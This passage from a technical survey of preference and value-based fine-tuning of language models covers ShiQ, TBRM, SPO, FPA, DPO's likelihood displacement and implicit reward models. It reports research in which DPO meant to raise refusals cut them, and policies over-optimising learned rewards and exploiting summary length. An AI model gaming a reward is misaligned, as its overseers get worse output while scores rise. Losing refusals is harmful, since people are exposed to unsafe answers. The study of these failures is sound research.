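The targets after an opening A are now 7 and 5. With zero reward they would be 5 and 5, which the logits already equal. This is potential-based shaping, with the reference model's log-sum-exp as the potential. It also fixes the constant that DPO leaves undetermined, so Q(s,a) is exactly β times the change in the logit and V(s) is β times the change in the log-sum-exp. In the example, the log-sum-exp rises from 5.693 to 7.127, and the change of 1.434 is the correct value.

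The third change deals with delay by adding up the equation from each token to the end of the answer, as in path consistency learning. For an answer with total reward R, the loss is the sum over tokens t of

[R − β Σ_{i≥t} log(π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)) − β(L(s_t) − L_ref(s_t))]².

The reward R appears in every term, so it affects the first token from the first update. The violation is the same as OREO's, except that the change in the log-sum-exp of the logits replaces the value network. Only the optimal policy has zero loss, provided that the data cover every answer the reference policy can generate.

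### What ShiQ was tested against

The clearest demonstration uses a five-by-five grid in which an agent can collect 4 points on the way to a goal worth 3. ShiQ consistently found both rewards. DPO and CoPG, which fits the difference in reward between two answers, missed the 4 points. However, ShiQ's training data included where each reward occurred, while the other methods used only totals or preferences. When all 7 points came at the goal, every method reached it.

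The language-model experiments used Cohere's 7-billion-parameter R7B model and fixed datasets. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, ShiQ earned about as much reward as CoPG while needing only one answer to each prompt instead of two. Both did better than DPO and DRO. On a benchmark where the model calls software functions over several turns, with a reward for each turn, ShiQ beat both CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO.

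These results support ShiQ as an offline method, especially when there are intermediate rewards. The main experiments include neither PPO nor GRPO, so they don't show whether ShiQ can replace policy-gradient methods.

### One violation for the whole answer

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, did make that comparison. Classical Bellman residual minimization squares the violation at each token and adds up the squares. Their method, TBRM, adds up the violations first and squares the total. For a prompt x, the values between the first token and the last cancel, leaving

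[L(x) − r/β + Σ_t log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))]².

This loss is DRO's loss divided by β², with the log-sum-exp of the first token's logits replacing DRO's value network. It handles delayed reward in the simplest way, by never splitting the reward between tokens.

TBRM fixes the level of the logits only at the prompt. Later logits affect the loss only through probabilities, so their additive constants stay arbitrary and can't be used to value a half-written answer. TBRM also leaves out ShiQ's subtraction of L_ref. The ShiQ paper tests a variant that differs from TBRM only in keeping this subtraction.

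L(x) may need to be very large. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used β = 0.002. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the reference model solves a problem half the time. The loss is then zero only when L(x) is 500 + log 0.5 ≈ 499, and nothing in pretraining brings L(x) near that value.

### What the guarantee requires

Yuan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy's penalised return falls short of the optimum by at most about

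√(H · C · (β²ε + H²d/n)),

up to constants and logarithms. H is the length of an answer in tokens, n is the number of recorded answers, and d measures the size of the space of possible networks. The error ε is how far training ended from the lowest achievable loss, and C measures how poorly the data cover the behaviour of other policies. If ε is zero, four times as many answers halve the bound, and answers ten times as long make it about 32 times larger.

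The theorem assumes that some setting of the network's parameters produces the optimal Q-values exactly, though a weaker result holds if the match is only approximate. It also assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the recorded answers are independent samples from a single policy. This can be any policy, which is the basis for the claim that TBRM works with off-policy data (answers that the current policy did not generate).

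The difficulty is that C can be very large for text. Although the loss is on whole answers, Yuan and colleagues show that C depends only on how often each state and action appear together in the data. In many tasks, this is a far weaker requirement than covering whole answers. But in text generation the state is the entire text so far, so the last state and action together identify the whole answer, and the two requirements are the same. The mismatch between two policies also multiplies from token to token. If each token contributes a factor of just 1.01, C is about 700 million for an answer of 2,048 tokens, the length used in the experiments. The guarantee therefore means little unless the old data resemble what the trained policy would write.

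### TBRM against PPO and GRPO

The experiments trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems, with the same number of training steps for every method. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Answers per problem | AIME 2024, 1.5B | Average, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | Average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5.0 | 23.8 | 10.6 | 25.8 |
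| PPO | 1 | 11.4 | 32.9 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 13.0 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 14.3 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 45.4 |

With equal numbers of answers, TBRM leads by about one point on average. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it beats PPO on 7 and ties on 3, and it beats GRPO on 9 and ties on 1. The table doesn't show variation between training runs. AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of 1.6 points there is about half a problem.

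With one answer per problem, TBRM used a third less memory than PPO on the 7B model and ran 1.3 times as fast, because it has no value network. GRPO also has no value network, and it used about the same resources as TBRM when both used four answers per problem. TBRM with one answer was 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four but scored about one point lower.

The current policy generated the training answers in all these runs, so the experiments show only that TBRM is competitive as an online method. The support for training it on old data comes from the theorem.

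In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Lianfa Li (2026) tried to make TBRM less noisy on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, by subtracting from each answer's violation the average violation of the other answers to the same prompt. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%, but single-attempt accuracy rose only from 55% to 56%. Single-attempt accuracy reached 64% when Li also relabelled failed attempts as correct solutions for the numbers they had reached.

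L(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the subtraction removes it. Li gives this version of the loss 80% to 99% of the weight, and it compares answers much as CoPG does, without treating logits as Q-values. So on one small task, most of the training signal came from a loss that doesn't use the log-sum-exp.

### Soft Policy Optimization builds Q from log-ratios

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, also train one network, but they don't read Q-values from its logits. They define the Q-value after token t as

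Q̂₀ + β Σ_{i≤t} log(π(a_i|s_i)/π_ref(a_i|s_i)),

where Q̂₀ is an estimate of the prompt's soft value. The network represents only the policy, and Q̂₀ is a stored number. To get it, they sample 800 solutions to each problem from the reference model before training and count how many pass the tests.

A Q-function built this way satisfies the soft Bellman equation at every token except the last, so training only needs to make the final Q-value equal the actual reward. This avoids the arbitrary constants and the need to pass values back token by token.

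A correct program gets a reward of 0 and a failed one gets −1, and β ≈ 1/11.5. If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, Q̂₀ is about −0.40. The log-ratios of a correct program should then add up to 0.40 × 11.5 = 4.6, which makes it 100 times more likely than under the reference model. The probability of every correct program rises by the same factor, so in theory the trained policy keeps the variety of the reference model's correct solutions.

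Cohen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competitive programming problems. With one attempt per problem, PPO solved 8.4%, compared with 6.0% for SPO trained on fresh programs and 6.3% for SPO trained on an equal mix of fresh and old ones. With ten attempts, SPO did better than PPO, whose ten-attempt score declined somewhat during training because it settled on one solution per problem. The better method therefore depends on whether a user can test several candidates.

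The experiment also tested training on old data, which included programs written by people, by a larger model and by earlier training runs. Adding these programs improved SPO's results and halved the number of programs it had to generate. SPO also ran 85% faster than PPO, mainly because the machines generating programs needed new copies of the policy only every ten batches. Sampling 800 solutions for each problem beforehand required additional computation.

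Estimating values in the middle of a program still helped. The researchers found the tokens where the chance of success changed most, ran ten completions from each, and trained the Q-values there towards the results. This improved performance significantly, whereas training on the same completions with only the final reward did not. Q-values that are consistent by construction can therefore still divide credit poorly.

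Cohen and colleagues suggest that the log-ratio scorers in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* solved problems poorly partly because their loss left out Q̂₀, the prompt's value. That may be true of the version trained by classification, but it can't explain why the DPO version was even less accurate, since the prompt's value cancels in the DPO loss.

### Future Policy Approximation is a policy gradient

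Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, also do arithmetic on logits, but their method, FPA, has no Q-function, no value and no Bellman equation. It trains on a fixed set of answers marked +1 or −1, raising the log-probability of correct ones and lowering that of incorrect ones. An ordinary version of this method weights each update by the current policy's probability of the answer, adjusted for length. FPA takes the weight from a guess at the future policy, whose logits are

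z + λ(z − z_ref).

If training has lowered the probability of a one-token wrong answer from 50% to 40% in a choice between two tokens, FPA with λ = 2 predicts that it will fall to 23%. FPA therefore reduces the penalty on that answer early, before the penalty damages steps that correct solutions share. The logits affect only the size of each update.

Oh and colleagues compared FPA with other offline methods on seven mathematics benchmarks. One of these methods was an offline version of A*-PO, which, like SPO, estimates the prompt's value before training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

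| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| A*-PO, offline | 44.8 | 46.0 | 29.6 |
| Policy gradient, current weights | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| Policy gradient, FPA weights | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

FPA reached 73% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in about 3 hours on two graphics cards, including an hour to generate the data. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, needed about 17 hours for a similar score. FPA uses a policy gradient, yet its speedup is as large as any claimed for a value-based loss.

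### Have value-based losses displaced policy gradients?

Value-based methods have not replaced policy gradients for training language models. A June 2026 survey reports that policy gradients, with or without a value network, "dominate current practice", and that value-based methods take extra design effort. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, describes GRPO as a standard approach for training reasoning models.

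Related losses have had some use at scale. Kimi k1.5's developers trained the model with a squared loss on whole answers. Yuan and colleagues consider this loss close to theirs, though it doesn't take the prompt's value from logits. Oh and colleagues report that LG AI Research has used SimPER, a special case of their ordinary offline policy gradient, for industrial post-training.

The main advantage claimed for value-based losses is that they can learn from old data, but researchers have since made policy gradients work better with it too. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) divides training into a few long stages, such as four, and generates all of a stage's answers before updating the policy. It relaxes GRPO's limits on update size and drops the parts of failed answers that destabilise training. Across five models, this matched or exceeded ordinary GRPO's performance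 in about half the time. Yoo and colleagues store past answers and reuse those that were much better or worse than expected, always alongside fresh ones. Their method outperformed ordinary GRPO with Qwen3 models of three sizes.

Direct comparisons on old data have given mixed results. OAPL beat an importance-weighted GRPO on stale answers, but in experiments by Oh and colleagues, A*-PO did worse than even the ordinary policy gradient on two of the three models and about as well on the third. However, A*-PO's inventors did not design it to train only on a fixed dataset.

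## How does training without a reward model go wrong?

During DPO training, the loss can fall steadily while the model becomes less likely to write the answers people preferred, more likely to write answers nobody compared, and eventually worse according to a judge. These problems are connected because any probability the recorded answers lose must go to other text.

### Preferred answers can become less likely

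The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose β = 0.1 and training starts from the reference policy, where the loss is 0.693. If the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 20, the difference is 30 and the loss drops to −log σ(3) = 0.049. The loss drops to the same value if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected answer's falls by 50, even though the model is then about 485 million times less likely to write the chosen answer than it was before training.

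*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for such a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as the same word with a space in front of it, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Developers can detect the fall by plotting the preferred answers' log-probabilities during training, but the plot doesn't show where the probability went.

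### What the average implicit reward predicts

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. If we average the implicit reward over answers that the reference policy writes, we get

E[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The average is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from its reference, which follows from the definition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

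The identity applies to the chosen answers because developers often create the reference policy by training a model to imitate those answers. The chosen answers then resemble samples from π_ref, so their average implicit reward should be close to −β KL(π_ref ‖ π). In a summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues found that the chosen answers' implicit reward declined after imitation training. Without that step, it stayed above zero and the average showed little trend.

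But the identity explains only part of what happens, because it doesn't limit the size of the decline or predict which answers gain probability. In the two-token example, the optimal policy's log-ratios are 0.760 for AA, −1.240 for AB, and −0.240 for each of the other two answers. They average −0.240, even though the probability of the best answer, AA, rises from 25% to 53%. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models that had skipped imitation training, so that step isn't necessary for it.

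### Preferring No to Never can raise Yes

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first trained each model by imitation, then with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs, and notable tokens that gained probability but differ in meaning from the preferred token.

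| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

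When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to variants of the preferred token. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

This happens because the network's last layer computes every token's logit from the same hidden vector h, which summarises the text so far. Each logit is the inner product of h with that token's vector, W(token). To raise the logit of No relative to that of Never, a gradient step moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never). This also changes every other token's logit, according to how well its vector aligns with that direction.

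Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the first of which represents agreement. Let No be (−2, 1), Never (−3, 0) and Yes (2, 1). The difference between No and Never is (1, 1). Adding it to h changes the logits by −1 for No, −3 for Never and +3 for Yes. The gap between No and Never grows by 2, which lowers the loss, but Yes gains the most. No and Never both express disagreement, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of it. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that displacement gets worse as the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens become more aligned.

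For longer answers, the hidden vectors matter too. The researchers add up the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen answer to get H_w, do the same for the rejected answer to get H_l, and compute

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

They call this the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To test it, they trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the groups with higher scores had more displacement in every model, while the chosen answers in the low-scoring groups became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

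### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The same mechanism can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused many unsafe requests and trained them with DPO to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and refusals were preferred. If both answers had the same label, a reward model ranked them.

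For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Models often refuse somewhat less when developers also train them to be helpful, but here the only goal was to make them refuse.

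Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, also lowered the refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen answer likely, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO also worked without displacement on a separate set of human-labeled answers from many different models.

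Displacement doesn't always harm a model. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so the displacement there may be mostly benign. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5 (without the factor β), but the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, while the model's choices at other tokens hardly change.

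### Why comparisons leave unseen answers free

The DPO loss doesn't change if both recorded answers to a prompt become less likely by the same factor, so the probability they lose can go to any unseen answer. The three-action example showed the same weakness in contrastive preference learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes fitting a policy directly to preferences as a regression with far more unknowns than equations. Its summarisation dataset has about 92,000 comparisons, and a single prompt has vastly more possible answers than that. Each comparison constrains only the difference in implicit reward between two answers. A real network can't adjust each answer's probability separately, so how it generalises determines which of the many policies with the same loss it learns.

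A separate reward model has the same gap in its training data and can also overrate answers that aren't in the dataset. But reinforcement learning generates answers from the current policy, including some that aren't in the dataset, and applies the penalty to them. DPO applies its penalty only through the log-ratios of answers in the dataset.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that every policy the two-stage method can produce also minimises the DPO loss, but that the two-stage method can't produce some policies that minimise it. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and people prefer the first to the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the second answer has a probability of zero, so DPO permits a policy that writes the third answer 90% of the time. The two-stage method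 can't produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a finite number, and the third answer's is zero.

Real language models rarely give an answer zero probability, so the protection is weaker in practice. Suppose the third answer has a reference probability of 0.1%, β is 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above the first. The two-stage optimum then produces it about 44 times as often as the first answer. The penalty helps only if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

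### Tests with unseen answers

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, using comparisons that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated unseen answers too, but PPO with the penalty still learned the best policy.

Rafailov and colleagues built a task closer to text generation, in which a policy chooses one of three branches at each step of a tree. The policy first imitated three paths and then trained on a single comparison. They tested DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at three values of β. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that aims for a fixed margin, and SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. All three often moved much of the probability to a few paths that appeared in neither the demonstrations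 nor the comparison. Results varied considerably between runs, and in some, DPO kept a lot of probability on the preferred path.

For their tests on real data, Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They marked the more helpful answer as preferred if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained on a different dataset to follow instructions. The table shows how DPO's results changed as they altered the data. The changes are cumulative except in the last row, and helpfulness is measured relative to a model released by SafeRLHF's creators.

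| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| First imitate safe answers from SafeRLHF | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Also drop pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| Also drop pairs with two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers | 99.9 | −2.96 |

Imitating the dataset's answers makes them more typical of the starting model, and this alone raised the safety rate by 16 points. Dropping pairs whose two answers were of the same type also helped, which agrees with what Razin and colleagues found for refusals. But helpfulness determined the preferred answer only in pairs where both answers were safe, so removing those pairs made the model much less helpful.

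The last row comes from iterative DPO, in which the current model generates new answers to compare and then trains on them, so the recorded answers again match what the model generates. In this experiment, though, a learned reward model selected the preferred answers, so the method again used the separate model that DPO was meant to remove.

The most severe failure was in competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a 34-billion-parameter model on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training. After one pass through the data, it solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO, which labelled newly generated programs by running tests, reached only 3.2%, so accurate labels and fresh answers were not enough to fix the problem on this task.

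### Over-optimisation without a separate proxy

Over-optimisation means that a policy keeps scoring better on a learned measure of quality while its real quality gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in the two-stage setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained a second on its labels, and optimised a policy against the second. Too much optimisation against the second model can lower the policy's score from the first.

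DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell.

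When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9B runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse as they diverged further from the reference. The 1B model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two losses, and with the 6.9B model it showed little or no over-optimisation. The researchers saw similar curves with DPO and SLiC on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on conversations.

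To describe the curves, they borrowed a formula from Gao and colleagues:

quality = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants a and b depend on the setting. Quality rises at first and peaks where log d = a/b − 1. This formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The experiments support the claim that quality rises and then falls more strongly than they support this particular formula.

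In these experiments, win rates also improved as the probabilities of the chosen answers began to fall, then worsened once those probabilities fell too far. A remedy that prevents all of this displacement could therefore prevent useful learning too.

Some of the over-optimisation involved summary length. The implicit reward correlated more strongly with length in smaller models and in models with a tighter limit on divergence. The researchers suggest that models with little capacity rely on simple features. But correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the models must also have been exploiting something else.

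Rafailov and colleagues use soft Q-values to suggest why weak penalties cause trouble. The soft value of an unfinished answer combines the Q-values of all possible next tokens, including those that never follow that text in the data. If one of these unseen tokens has too high a Q-value, the soft value is also too high, and a small β makes this worse by giving more weight to the largest Q-value. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference policy and should both have a Q-value of 1, but the unseen one has a Q-value of 2. The soft value should be 1, but it is 1.62 with β = 1 and 1.93 with β = 0.1. This explanation is plausible, but DPO never uses these values as training targets, and the researchers did not test the explanation separately.

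The decline is also hard to detect from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out comparisons had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak and came entirely from differences between model sizes. To know when to stop training, a developer has to generate text and have someone judge it. Inverse preference learning similarly needs a stopping rule for its policy.

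### How well have people compared the remedies?

Im and colleagues propose a remedy that limits the total probability of the two recorded answers. They attribute displacement to missing normalisation, but this description is misleading because a language model's probabilities always sum to one. What the DPO loss leaves free is how much of that total the recorded pair keeps. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

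λ [log((p_w + p_l)/(p_w,ref + p_l,ref))]²,

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers after adjusting for length. Training can still move probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, but it incurs a cost if the total rises or falls.

They trained three models on UltraFeedback and compared N-DPO with DPO, DPO plus an imitation term, and DPOP, a 2024 loss that adds a term to keep the chosen answer likely. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the average change in points on seven general benchmarks.

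| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2 / – | 18.8 / – | 4.5 / – |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.2 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO with imitation | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPOP | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

N-DPO beat ordinary DPO on both measures for all three models. On Llama, its win rate was 15% higher in relative terms, although the paper claims more than 20%. N-DPO's penalty helped less when added to SimPO. It slightly lowered the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral and Llama, and on OLMo it raised the win rate but lowered performance on the general benchmarks by about 4 points.

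The comparison with older remedies is less convincing. Adding the imitation term cut Llama's win rate from 18.8% before training to 4.1%. This drop suggests that UltraFeedback's answers were poor examples for Llama to imitate, or that the baseline needed different settings. Im and colleagues searched for good settings for each method, but they did not test filtering by CHES score or measure how often a model refuses unsafe requests.

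Other recent papers differ on what to do with pairs of similar answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding them. Its method, MixDPO, presents the data in a planned order. On UltraFeedback, with one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it outperformed both DPOP and DPO with an imitation term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as evidence about an underlying objective instead of directly widening the gap between the two answers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) leaves the data unchanged and replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the penalty with other measures of distance from the reference policy.

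In each comparison described here, the team that proposed the winning remedy also ran the test. Im and colleagues ran the broadest one, using three models and the same training data for every method. Razin and colleagues provide the best evidence on safety, because they measured refusals directly, but filtering discarded at least 85% of their pairs whenever it worked. A developer who needs a model to be both helpful and safe can't tell from these results whether to filter the data or change the loss.

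## Is the implicit reward as good a judge as a separate reward model?

A DPO-trained model can score any answer, including one written by a person or another model, as β times the answer's log-ratio. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers or to label new comparisons. In principle the log-ratio can represent any preferences that a separate reward model could fit, so any difference in how well the two judge answers must come from training and generalisation.

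To compare the two kinds of reward, researchers train one copy of a language model with DPO and turn another copy into an explicit reward model, using the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry loss. In the explicit model, a linear layer turns the hidden vector for the complete answer into a score. They then count how often each copy scores the chosen answer higher in pairs that neither copy trained on. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Familiar test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, while shifted ones have prompts or answers from elsewhere.

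### Familiar and shifted data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran this test with three language models and six preference datasets. They trained on one of three datasets at a time (human comparisons from HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, or GPT-4 judgements from UltraFeedback) and tested on all six. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three training sets.

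| Model | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, DPO | Shifted data, explicit | Shifted data, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

On familiar data, the DPO reward and the explicit reward models were equally accurate. On shifted data, the DPO reward was about 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate in the worst case. But the explicit models also lost about 10 points on the shifted data, so most of the drop was common to both kinds of reward.

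The result also held when Lin and colleagues changed only the answers, and when they changed only the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. But with Gemma-2B, the DPO reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of training set and shifted test set, once by less than a tenth of a point. It also did better on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, after training on Chatbot Arena (60% against 56%), but worse after training on the other two datasets.

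Other researchers have found a gap even on familiar data. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports lower validation accuracy for DPO than for a separate reward model on Reddit summaries, across three model sizes and four random seeds, with the training data in the same order for both methods. It suggests that the DPO reward is harder to train because a reward model's linear layer can easily produce a large change in reward, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

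### Judging answers that the model cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the difficulty of DPO's task can't explain the gap in ranking accuracy, though this is a common explanation. An explicit reward model only has to recognise a good answer, while a DPO-trained model is also supposed to write one, and writing is often harder than checking.

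Their argument starts from the fact that the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy. Suppose we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Every correct answer now has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the factor is only about 2.7. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy would solve it fewer than three times in a billion, yet its implicit reward would rank every correct answer above every incorrect one.

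The proof shows that such a policy exists, but training might not find it. Razin and colleagues therefore trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. On new networks of ten points, the DPO reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The DPO-trained model never wrote a valid route itself when asked, even for the networks in its training data. This agrees with the earlier result in which a DPO-trained model was the best at choosing mathematical solutions and the worst at writing them.

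### Why a synonym may gain nothing

Razin and colleagues propose instead that the implicit reward depends too much on the particular words in an answer. For example, suppose a model gives one-word answers, people prefer "yes" to "no", and training can change only the network's last layer. The model initially gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 30%, and "no" and "never" 10% each.

A small DPO step might raise the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lower that of "no" by 0.1. The logits of "sure" and "never" stay the same, but their log-probabilities both fall by about 0.04 because the probabilities must still sum to one. The two words therefore still have equal implicit rewards, and the model has learned nothing about which of them people would prefer.

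An explicit reward model can do better because it scores the hidden vector of the finished answer. Suppose the hidden vectors are (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.8, 0.5) for "sure" and (−0.9, 0.4) for "never". Training the model to score "yes" above "no" produces a linear layer that gives higher scores to vectors with a larger first number. It therefore also scores "sure" above "never", even though neither word appeared in training.

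For longer answers, the researchers calculate how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other answer y. To first order, the explicit reward changes in proportion to

h(y) · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)],

where h is the hidden vector of a prompt and its complete answer. So y gains reward if its hidden vector is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of positions, one in y and one in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden vectors by a coefficient that depends on the tokens at those positions. For the chosen answer, the coefficient is positive if the tokens match. It can be negative if they differ, especially if each would have been a likely substitute for the other. In the example above, it is 0.36 for "yes" with "yes" and −0.44 for "yes" with "sure". Raising the reward of a chosen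 answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

The paper's theorem about unseen words makes several assumptions:

- The hidden vectors stay fixed, so training changes only the last layer.
- Every training answer is one token long.
- Both kinds of reward can fit the training comparisons perfectly.
- Training uses gradient descent with a small enough step size.

Under these conditions, both rewards eventually rank every training pair correctly. For pairs of single tokens that never appeared as training answers, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50%, however good the hidden vectors are. The explicit reward eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the linear rule that separates the training pairs by the widest margin does. If the hidden vectors capture meaning well, that could be every new pair.

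Fixed hidden vectors are a strong assumption. When the hidden vectors can move, training does affect unseen words, as in the earlier example where preferring "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. That effect isn't necessarily helpful, but it means the theorem's 50% figure doesn't apply to ordinary training. All the experiments trained the whole network, so their hidden vectors could move.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

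In a small controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

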